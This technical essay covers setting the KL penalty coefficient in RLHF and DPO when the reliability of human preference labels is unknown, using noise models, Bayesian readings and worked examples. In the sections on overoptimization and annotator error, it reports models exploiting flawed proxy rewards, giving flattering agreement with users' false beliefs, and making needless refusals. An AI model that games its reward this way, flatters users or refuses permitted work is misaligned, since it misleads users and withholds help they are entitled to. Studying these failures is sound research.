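# Setting KL regularization strength when the reliability of human feedback is unknown

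## What the KL coefficient does and why it is hard to choose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers start from a model that already follows instructions, fit a scoring model to the judgements, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Because the scores only estimate what people want, most implementations subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by the KL coefficient, λ. The larger λ is, the closer the trained model stays to the starting one.

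The right value of λ depends on how much the scores can be trusted, which depends on the people who supplied the judgements. Usually nobody knows how reliable those people were, because questions like "which of these replies is more helpful?" have no known correct answers to check their judgements against.

### From comparisons to a proxy reward

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and records which response they prefer. Some interfaces allow more detailed answers. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes early work at Anthropic that used an eight-point scale, though the researchers still reduced each answer to a binary label before training. The label is only relative, so the preferred response may be wrong if the other one was worse.

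Behind the labels stands the quality that people actually care about, the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat it as something nobody observes, and let a large model play its part in their simulations. The usual link between gold reward and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If responses A and B have gold rewards r_A and r_B, an annotator prefers A with probability

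$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/s}}$$

where s is the noise scale: how large a difference in reward must be before annotators choose consistently. A gap of one s gives A 73% of the votes, a gap of two gives 88%, and a gap of a fifth of s gives 55%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

To turn labels into scores, developers replace a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, the proxy reward r̂, and train the model on the labelled pairs. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r̂_chosen − r̂_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 if both responses get the same score, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if the rejected response scores 2 higher. Because the loss does not include the noise scale s, the proxy reward is measured in units of s.

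### The penalty and what it buys

The starting model, or reference policy π_ref, and the model in training, π, each assign a probability to every response. The KL divergence of π from π_ref is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference gives each 50%. A policy that moves to 90/10 has a divergence of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, and one that moves to 100/0 has a divergence of 0.69 nats. If the reference instead gives one response only 1% and training raises it to 50%, the divergence is 1.61 nats. The KL term therefore penalizes a policy more for adopting a response that the reference almost never produces than for favoring one that the reference already produces half the time.

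The objective in RLHF is expected reward minus λ times KL:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt and y the response. The optimal policy has a closed form, in which the reference probability of each response is multiplied by e^(r̂/λ) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the proxy scores one response 1 point above the other in the 50/50 example, the optimal policy picks the higher-scoring response 52% of the time at λ = 10, 73% of the time at λ = 1, and practically always at λ = 0.1. The proxy scores are the same in all three cases, but a smaller λ gives the one-point difference more weight.

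Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason matters more here, because a reward model fitted to comparisons between ordinary responses has to extrapolate once the policy writes unusual ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes the resulting failure from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model does improve its score on the proxy, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the intended goal.

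As of 2026, developers differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports that those who keep it mostly fix λ at a small value, such as 0.05 in the open-source training library open-instruct. Many have dropped the penalty where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, and some recent recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, also omit it. Lambert's explanation is that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned ones. The choice of λ therefore matters most where the reward comes from human opinion.

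### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Their derivation runs the closed form backwards. If the best policy is the reference multiplied by e^(r/λ), then the reward of a response equals λ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except the difference. Substituting gives a loss written entirely in terms of the policy:

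$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. The DPO coefficient β equals λ/s. Rafailov and colleagues leave out the noise scale, in effect setting s to 1, and so for them β and λ are the same number. (A reader who opens the papers will meet β in other meanings too. For Aouad and colleagues it is the noise scale, and some theorists use it for 1/λ.)

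DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. To express a 73% preference, the ratio of their probabilities has to shift from the reference model's ratio by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Each update also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders against the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that models can degenerate without this weighting. But once a policy is fairly good, many of the pairs it orders against the label are mislabeled, and these get the most weight.

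### Four ways feedback goes wrong

Labels depart from gold reward for different reasons, and buying more labels cures only some of them.

When two responses are almost equally good, people choose between them almost at random. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulates this by adding independent noise to the value of each option, so the noise in the gap between two options has √2 times the standard deviation of either option's noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the worse option is chosen 24% of the time when the gap equals one standard deviation of a single option's noise, and less than 2% of the time when the gap is three times as large. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for such errors, and they are informative because the rate at which people disagree about a pair shows how far apart the responses are. More labels resolve close pairs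 but raise the annotation cost. For preferences about audio clips, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates that moderate reliability requires three times the annotation cost and good reliability nine times.

A tired annotator may click the wrong button or skim. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews about annotation work, traces such slips to fatigue and to shortcuts like judging sentiment from keywords. Unlike errors on close calls, slips can reverse the label on an easy comparison. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates the two kinds of error separately, with one annotator that follows a Bradley–Terry rule and another that flips labels with a fixed probability ε.

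If labels flip at random with a probability ε below one half, enough labels will still show which of two responses people prefer, but they will understate the size of the gap. Suppose people truly prefer A 95% of the time and 10% of labels flip. A then wins 86% of the recorded comparisons on average, and collecting more labels does not bring that figure closer to 95%. On the log-odds scale that the proxy learns, the gap shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8. Recovering its true size requires a correction for ε.

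**Differences between annotators.** Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, though each may be perfectly consistent. Pooled labels hide these differences. If 60% of annotators firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the totals look the same as if every annotator were nearly indifferent. To estimate the 60% accurately, developers need labels from a wider range of annotators rather than more labels from the same few. More data cannot settle whether 60% is the right target, because that depends on whose preferences should count.

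The boundary between difference and error is also blurry. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some responses express no preference, because the annotator had none and answered anyway. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Purely random inconsistency should mostly have cancelled out, so this inconsistency was biased.

Annotators tend to share certain errors, such as favouring longer answers, familiar formatting and agreement with the user. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a preference for fluent but wrong answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that independent errors centred on the true preference average out as labels accumulate, but errors that lean persistently one way remain, even if each annotator works alone. Checks based on agreement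 miss these persistent errors because the annotators agree. The paper suggests that sustained stress could cause such an error by making annotators' judgement drift. This hypothesis is untested, but the statistical point doesn't depend on it.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated the effect of unreliable annotators by contaminating the training data of models that predict preference scores. When half the data was contaminated by annotators who consistently scored too high or too low, the share of variance that the models explained fell below 0.40.

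The effect of errors that annotators share also depends on λ. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a reward model fitted to unlimited data, which removes sampling noise. If annotators are biased towards agreeing with a user's false belief, the reward can have the same bias, and optimization amplifies it. When the KL penalty is strong, agreement rises by approximately its covariance with reward under the reference policy, divided by λ, so halving λ roughly doubles the rise.

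Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, comparing 64 agreeing responses with 64 correcting ones for each prompt. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring response from larger sets of samples made the selected answers more sycophantic, while on the rest it made them less so. The experiment cannot prove that the bias towards agreement came from annotators, since a weak reward model might fail to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The bias is equally harmful for someone choosing λ whichever of these caused it.

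### Why held-out preferences cannot settle it

In RLHF, λ cannot be tuned in the standard way, by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. The reward model is trained with a loss that does not include λ, so its accuracy on held-out pairs is the same whatever value of λ is used later.

Although β appears in DPO's loss, preference data alone may not determine its value. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be represented by some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. A flexible enough policy therefore fits the same preferences equally well at β = 0.5 and β = 0.05, but moves ten times as far from the reference, in log-ratio terms, at the lower value. In practice, limited data and early stopping make the fit depend on β, but choosing β by held-out score then selects the value that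 best predicts more labels of the same kind, including the incorrect ones.

When the rate of label errors is unknown, held-out accuracy doesn't show how far a proxy can be trusted. Suppose a team has 20,000 comparisons, 2,000 of them labelled by two annotators who agree 68% of the time, and trains a proxy that matches 70% of held-out labels. Assuming that reversed labels are independent of the proxy's own mistakes, the proxy orders 80% of pairs correctly if one label in six is reversed. If three in ten are reversed, it orders every pair correctly, and all its apparent errors are annotator errors. The 68% agreement rate is compatible with either case, depending on how often the two annotators err together. The first case calls for much more caution than the second.

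If random errors reverse fewer than half of the held-out labels, a team can still use them to choose between reward models, because the better of two proxies scores higher on average. Setting λ, however, requires knowing how accurate the proxy is, not just which proxy is better. Even the ranking becomes unreliable when the training and held-out labels share the same errors. For example, if annotators favour length, a proxy that has learned to favour length scores better on held-out labels than one that has not.

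The pairs in the dataset also differ from the responses that the trained policy will write. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) observes that accuracy on a fixed dataset does not account for how likely the trained model is to produce those responses. It also cites evidence that this accuracy correlates little with win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model's fresh output to a baseline's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) calls human win rate the gold standard, but notes that it is costly and can be biased by the make-up of the worker pool. Collecting new ratings of the policy's own responses removes the mismatch, but does not correct for a taste for flattery that the new raters share with the old.

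### The cost of a wrong setting

If λ is too high, the model stays close to the reference and training makes little use of the feedback the team paid for. The model keeps the reference's faults, including those that annotators marked correctly and consistently.

If λ is too low, the policy exploits errors in the proxy reward. This leads to overoptimization, where proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. Lambert lists stock phrases, hedging, flattery, and needless refusals as symptoms in early chat models. In worse cases, the text breaks down into repetition or switches language.

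Experiments that vary the coefficient tend to find that an intermediate value works best. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried three values and obtained its strongest final results with the middle one, 0.03, on tests of knowledge, mathematics and chat. Larger values held the updates back, and smaller ones made the gains less stable. Because the experiment tried only three values and adjusted a second setting along with the coefficient, it is weak evidence for using 0.03 elsewhere. A similar tradeoff appeared in a recipe for terminal-using agents that Lambert describes, where a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the developers eventually set it to zero.

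A penalty that is too weak is harder to notice than one that is too strong. An overly strong penalty keeps the measured divergence near zero, so the team can see the problem and run again with a smaller λ. When the penalty is too weak, the training log can look healthy because the only reward it records is the proxy, which is still rising.

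## The coefficient as the strength of a prior

Held-out preferences and the training log cannot determine λ, so a team needs some interpretation of what the number means. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training with a KL penalty has the form of a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and λ sets how heavily the evidence counts. They acknowledged that this interpretation gave little guidance on choosing hyperparameters. A simple model of noise fills part of that gap by giving a formula for λ with two inputs, only one of which can come from data.

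### The optimal policy as a posterior

For a single prompt, the objective is J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − λ KL(π‖π_ref). To prove that the closed form given earlier maximizes it, write that policy as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z. When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference policy cancels and what remains is

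$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only maximizer, and any other policy falls short of the maximum by λ times its divergence from π\*. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use this shortfall to measure the harm from training on a faulty score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to models that cannot represent π\* exactly. Within any restricted set of policies, the objective is highest for the policy with the smallest divergence from π\*.

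For the earlier pair of equally likely responses, with rewards of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the objective is 0.62 for the optimal policy and 0.50 for the reference policy. The difference, 0.12, is the KL divergence of the reference policy from the optimal policy.

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one, and the formula for π\* does the same. The parallel is easiest to see in the odds between two responses, where Z drops out:

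$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference model produces response A 1% of the time and response B 99% of the time, and A scores 3 points higher. At λ = 3, the evidence multiplies A's odds by 2.7, which raises its probability to about 3%. At λ = 1, the factor is 20 and the probability rises to 17%. At λ = 0.5, the factor is 403 and the probability rises to 80%.

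Halving λ squares the factor e^(r/λ), just as a second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would. So 1/λ works as a count of how many times training applies the same reward. Some training recipes raise this count without changing λ, by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds lead to the original reference times e^(kr/λ), the same optimum as a single round at λ/k. A team that trains for five rounds at λ = 0.1, resetting the reference between them, is therefore aiming at the optimum for λ = 0.02. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the proxy reward, but gold reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower coefficient. The formula for π\* describes only the endpoint of training, and the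 path training takes evidently affects the result too.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes training with no KL penalty as an infinite update that treats the reward as "absolute truth". It suggests bounded rewards as one protection. If all scores lie within a range of R points, the log-odds between two responses can shift by at most R/λ.

### What the reward is evidence of

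A likelihood is the probability of some observation, so the analogy needs an observation whose probability is determined by the reward. Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no "optimality variable" and set the probability that a text is optimal to e^r, where r is the text's reward. This is a valid probability only if rewards are never positive. In their example, r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The posterior is then the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

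Their derivation sets the coefficient to 1. With a different coefficient λ, e^(r/λ) is the probability of inoffensiveness raised to the power 1/λ. A text with a 90% chance of passing one reader gets a weight of 0.81 at λ = 0.5, as if two independent readers both had to pass it, and 0.35 at λ = 0.1, as if ten did. For a text with a 50% chance, the weight is 0.25 at λ = 0.5 and 0.001 at λ = 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that the choice of target should be separated from the method of reaching it. One method is RL with a KL penalty, which statisticians call variational inference because it adjusts a model until it approximates the posterior. Another is sampling. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged, runs several attempts at a task in parallel, and at chosen steps drops unpromising attempts and duplicates promising ones.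 As the number of attempts grows, the remaining attempts approximate draws from π\*. On three agent benchmarks, this method beat prompting and, with enough computation, a standard RL method that needs access to a model's weights. Because λ is part of the target, a team has to choose it whichever method it uses.

### How noise enters

Everything so far treats the reward as what people want. In practice the team has a proxy, r̂ = r + e, where r is gold reward and e is error. Assume that, across the responses the reference writes to a prompt, r is normal with mean m and variance σ_r², and that e is normal with mean zero and variance σ_e² and independent of r. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected gold reward of a response with a known proxy score, which in this notation is

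$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r] = m + \rho\,(\hat r - m), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here ρ is the reliability of the proxy. When quality and error have equal variance, ρ is 0.5, and a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. The other point is expected to be error, because selecting responses for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score.

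What the team wants to maximize is gold reward minus the price of divergence, c, for each nat of departure from the reference. It can't see r, so it uses the best estimate. The substitution loses nothing as long as the policy favors responses purely by their proxy scores. Such a policy changes how often each score turns up, but the average gold reward of responses with a given score stays where it was. Leaving out the constant, the objective becomes

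$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho\,\hat r] - c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \rho\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{c}{\rho}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

The factor ρ in front does not change which policy is best. The team should therefore train on the raw proxy with

$$\lambda = \frac{c}{\rho}$$

With c = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, λ is 0.1. It would be 0.05 for a perfect proxy and 0.2 for one with a reliability of 0.25. As ρ approaches zero, λ grows without limit and the policy stays at the reference, which is the right response to a score that is pure noise. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also allows the weight on the reward to be zero or negative, for proxies so misaligned that a higher score predicts lower gold reward. Independent noise cannot cause this, but errors that are negatively correlated with gold reward can. The slope of gold reward on proxy, which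 can be negative, then replaces ρ.

The ρ in this formula applies only to differences between responses to the same prompt, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the policy. A proxy that scores answers to easy questions above answers to hard ones could look very reliable over a whole dataset and still be poor at distinguishing two answers to the same question. The formula also assumes that r̂ and r share a scale, but a proxy fitted to comparisons is in units of the noise scale s, which is also why β equals λ/s in DPO.

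Shrinking the proxy does not make it more accurate. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) proved that, given several imperfect scores and a small set of gold labels, the best reward to use when the policy moves only slightly is the expected gold reward given all the scores. The remaining error is the variance in gold reward that the scores do not explain, and recombining the same scores cannot remove it. A team that wants better evidence to justify a smaller λ has to find scores that carry new information.

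### How far the policy moves, and what it gains

Under the same normal model, both the divergence and the gain have simple formulas. Let v be the variance of the proxy under the reference, so v = σ_r² + σ_e². Multiplying a normal density by e^(r̂/λ) and completing the square gives another normal density with the same variance, but with its mean higher by v/λ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance:

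$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{(v/\lambda)^2}{2v} = \frac{v}{2\lambda^2}$$

This is the divergence between distributions of scores, which equals the divergence between distributions of responses because the policy changes a response's probability only through its score. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for λ = 1, where the divergence is half the reward's variance.

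Gold reward rises by ρ times as much as the proxy:

$$\text{gold gain} = \frac{\rho v}{\lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, \hat r)}{\lambda} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\lambda}$$

Sargood and colleagues give a version that does not assume normal distributions. The gain always equals the covariance between gold reward and the factor by which the policy multiplies each response's probability. If the policy changes only slightly, this reduces to the covariance between gold reward and the proxy, divided by λ. Shapira and colleagues applied this rule to agreement with users' false beliefs.

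If quality and error both have variance 1 and λ is 0.5, the gain is 2 and the divergence is 4 nats. Whether the gain justifies the divergence depends on c. The table uses c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, for which the formula gives λ = 1.

| λ | Divergence (nats) | Gold gain | Price of divergence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
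| 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 8 | −4 |

A team that ignored the noise would set λ equal to c, at 0.5. It would see the largest gold gain it could reasonably hope for, but the divergence would offset all of it, leaving the team no better off than with the reference policy. In this model, whatever the variances, using half the right λ eliminates the net benefit, while using double the right λ loses only a quarter of it.

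That asymmetry is a reason to lean towards the larger coefficient when ρ is uncertain. Suppose c is 0.05 and the team cannot tell whether ρ is 0.5 or 0.8, so the right λ is either 0.1 or 0.0625. Choosing 0.1 when 0.0625 was right loses 14% of the achievable net benefit, while choosing 0.0625 when 0.1 was right loses 36%.

Karczewski and colleagues also measure how close an imperfect reward can bring a policy to the ideal one, which training on the gold reward would produce. If the imperfect reward explains a share R² of the variance in the gold reward, training on it leaves a share 1 − R² of the original divergence between the reference and ideal policies. For a properly shrunk proxy, R² equals the reliability ρ, so training on a proxy with a reliability of 0.5 removes half of that divergence.

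The normal model behind these formulas is reasonable only when λ is not much smaller than the standard deviation of proxy scores within a prompt. With both variances at 1 and λ = 0.1, the formulas give a divergence of 100 nats and a gold gain of ten standard deviations, and no model writes responses that good. If the standard deviation of proxy scores is 0.2, the same λ moves the average score by two standard deviations with a divergence of 2 nats, which is believable.

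Training may also stop short of the optimum. Karczewski and colleagues trained a molecule generator that takes the desired reward as an input. At moderate settings, it shifted the predicted properties by only 50–54% of what the exact formula implied. They did not use RL, so the figure does not apply to RL runs, but a team should measure the divergence its run reaches rather than assume the formula's value.

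A more serious weakness is that ρ measures reliability on responses sampled from the reference policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues point out that a judge can agree with experts on typical outputs but overrate a few rare ones, and these errors would barely change a reliability estimate based on typical outputs. Gao and colleagues note that if the proxy's errors were only independent noise, gold reward would keep rising with proxy reward. In their experiments gold reward eventually fell, so the proxy must also have had other kinds of error.

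### When some scores are less certain than others

Using a single ρ means assuming that the proxy is equally reliable everywhere. If reliability differs between prompts, then by the same argument each prompt gets its own coefficient. With c = 0.05, a kind of question where ρ is 0.25 needs λ = 0.2, and one where ρ is 0.8 needs λ = 0.0625. If reliability differs between responses to the same prompt, no choice of λ is enough, and the reward has to change.

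Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out how. They replace the single score for a response with a probability distribution that has mean μ and variance σ². Following the Bayesian reading literally means averaging the likelihood e^(r/λ) over this distribution. For a normal distribution, the result is the same as training on an effective reward of

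$$\tilde r = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

Uncertainty raises the reward because the exponential function curves upwards. The chance that a response is much better than expected therefore adds more to the average than the chance that it is much worse subtracts.

The cautious alternative is to imagine an adversary who picks the distribution of rewards, subject to a KL penalty with weight λ for departing from the distribution the team believes in. The effective reward is then μ − σ²/(2λ), with the variance term subtracted instead of added.

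Choosing between the optimistic and cautious rules can reverse a ranking. Suppose response A has a mean reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and response B has a mean of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reference policy produces them equally often, and λ is 0.1. Using the means alone, the optimal policy picks B 88% of the time. Under the optimistic rule, A scores 1.05 and B scores 1.65, so the policy picks B 99.8% of the time. Under the cautious rule, A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.75, so it picks B 12% of the time.

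A neutral option is to make no correction in either direction. The objective behind λ = c/ρ is average gold reward minus a penalty, and the average depends only on μ. Optimism enters only if the team treats e^(r/λ) as a likelihood. That would be a poor reason to adopt it in a final training run, since it pushes the policy towards the responses whose rewards are most uncertain. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which cautious rules reduced reward hacking when used with ensembles, which are sets of separately trained reward models. They also cite a warning that the members of an ensemble can share the same flaws, in which case their scores agree and the variance looks small.

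The cautious rule also has practical limits. A standard reward model outputs a single score without a variance, and a variance estimated from an ensemble of five has a typical relative error of about 71%. The correction also grows as λ shrinks, and Hahami and colleagues show that at small values it can push the effective reward below the lowest score any ensemble member gave. They use one coefficient for both the KL penalty and the adversary, but say the two do different jobs and need not be equal, so a team that adopts the cautious rule strictly has a second number to choose. If the variance is the same for every response, the correction is a constant and cancels, so none of this matters.

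### Where the analogy breaks down

The term e^(r/λ) is used to compare responses once the team has settled on a reward function. It differs from the likelihood of the preference data, which measures how plausible a candidate reward function is and, under the Bradley–Terry model, has one factor for each comparison. Reading e^(r/λ) as a likelihood means treating the response's optimality as an observation, although nobody observed it. Formally, this reading also requires rewards with an upper limit, and Hahami and colleagues accept that it is informal for normally distributed rewards.

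In some settings, the exponential of a reward is a likelihood. Karczewski and colleagues describe the wanted output by a noisy measurement of its features, such as the content of an image. If the measurement error is normal, the likelihood of an output is exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is its distance from the measurement and σ² is the error variance. If the reward is −d²/2, then λ equals σ². For language models, Hubinger and colleagues similarly propose asking people for the probability that a response has some property and using its logarithm as the reward. Ordinary scores from comparisons are not log-likelihoods, and for them noise determines λ only in part.

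The analogy is also misleading about what happens as data accumulate. In ordinary Bayesian inference, each observation adds a factor to the likelihood, and the evidence eventually outweighs the prior. Here, more comparisons at best reduce the error variance and so raise ρ, which lowers λ but never below c. Suppose quality has variance 1 and c is 0.05. If four times as many labels cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25, ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and λ falls from 0.1 to 0.0625. Twenty times the original number of labels would bring λ to about 0.053. Errors that annotators share would keep it well above 0.05.

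Learning theorists build the same assumption into their problems. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) considers a learner that tries options with noisy rewards over many rounds, and compares it with the best policy for a fixed penalty. A learner can do very well by that standard without doing well on reward alone. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) warns that choosing a stronger penalty to get a better guarantee changes the objective and may make it trivial. With a strong enough penalty, the reference policy is already nearly optimal and the learner needs no data. Because λ defines the objective, comparing how well a learner meets the objectives set by different values of λ will not identify the right value.

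A rival approach does not use c. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a lower bound on the improvement in gold reward that depends on the correlation between proxy and gold reward under the reference policy. Maximizing the bound gives a penalty coefficient equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − correlation²). In the normal model the squared correlation is ρ, so the coefficient is 0.71 standard deviations when ρ is 0.5 and zero when the proxy is perfect. The bound holds for any arrangement of errors, so it is much safer than an average over independent noise. But the coefficient applies to the square root of the χ² divergence, which penalizes rare responses far more heavily than KL does. Laidlaw and colleagues say it is less clear how to set the coefficient for KL, and in their experiments they tried a wider range of values for it. On a language-model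 task that started from a median gold reward of 16.37, the best χ² setting reached 16.94 and the best KL setting 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Training without any penalty ended at 9.16.

Their coefficient falls to zero for a perfect proxy because they value closeness to the reference only as protection against errors. Korbak and colleagues hold that this closeness has value in itself. They argue that even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that answers every prompt with the highest-scoring text. They allow that a user may want only the best output in translation or summarization, though even there a full distribution can be useful, for example to show how sure the model is.

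A translation service might therefore set c at 0.01 and a brainstorming tool at 0.1. With the same annotators and the same ρ of 0.5, the first should train at λ = 0.02 and the second at 0.2, and a team could not show that either value was wrong by estimating label noise. A team can make the judgement concrete by considering a policy that always picks the highest-scoring of six samples. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, this policy diverges from the reference model by about one nat, so c is the smallest improvement in gold reward per response that would justify giving up that much of the reference model's variety.

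## Fixing the scales before tuning

After choosing a KL coefficient λ, a team still has to convert it into a setting its training code accepts. In DPO that setting is β, which combines λ with the annotators' noise scale. β also changes the size of each training update, so lowering it to let the policy move further can make the policy move less.

### Why the data determine only a ratio

As the derivation of DPO showed, the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses differ by λΔ, where Δ is the margin:

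$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the recorded preference is therefore

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_w - r_l}{s}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{s}\,\Delta\right) = \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{s}$$

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives the coefficient this way and notes that λ and s enter the likelihood only through their ratio. The ambiguity comes from the Bradley–Terry model. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, doubling the noise scale has the same effect as halving every reward gap, so a pair that annotators labeled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. Doubling all the rewards as well restores every choice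 probability to its original value, including the 90% for this pair.

The team with 20,000 comparisons has two annotators who agree 68% of the time. If they err independently and every pair has the same gap, each must pick the better response 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Under Bradley–Terry, 80% means a gap of 1.39 noise scales. That could be 1.39 points of quality with s = 1 or 0.139 points with s = 0.1, and the team could not distinguish the two by collecting more comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a broader result for annotators whose attention varies between pairs. It adds that a Bayesian prior does not solve the problem either; where the likelihood is flat, the posterior only repeats the prior.

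Two teams can therefore use the same β for different reasons. Suppose both measure quality on a seven-point scale. The first runs a translation service, wants a λ of 0.05 points per nat, and has consistent annotators with a noise scale of 0.5 points. The second builds a brainstorming tool, wants a λ of 0.2, and has annotators with a noise scale of 2 points. Both train at β = 0.1. When one response is a full point better, the first team's annotators prefer it 88% of the time and the second team's 62%. The margins that fit these preferences are 20 nats for the first team and 5 nats for the second. If the first team then hires the second team's annotators and leaves β at 0.1, its λ quadruples to 0.2. To keep λ at 0.05, it would have to lower β to 0.025.

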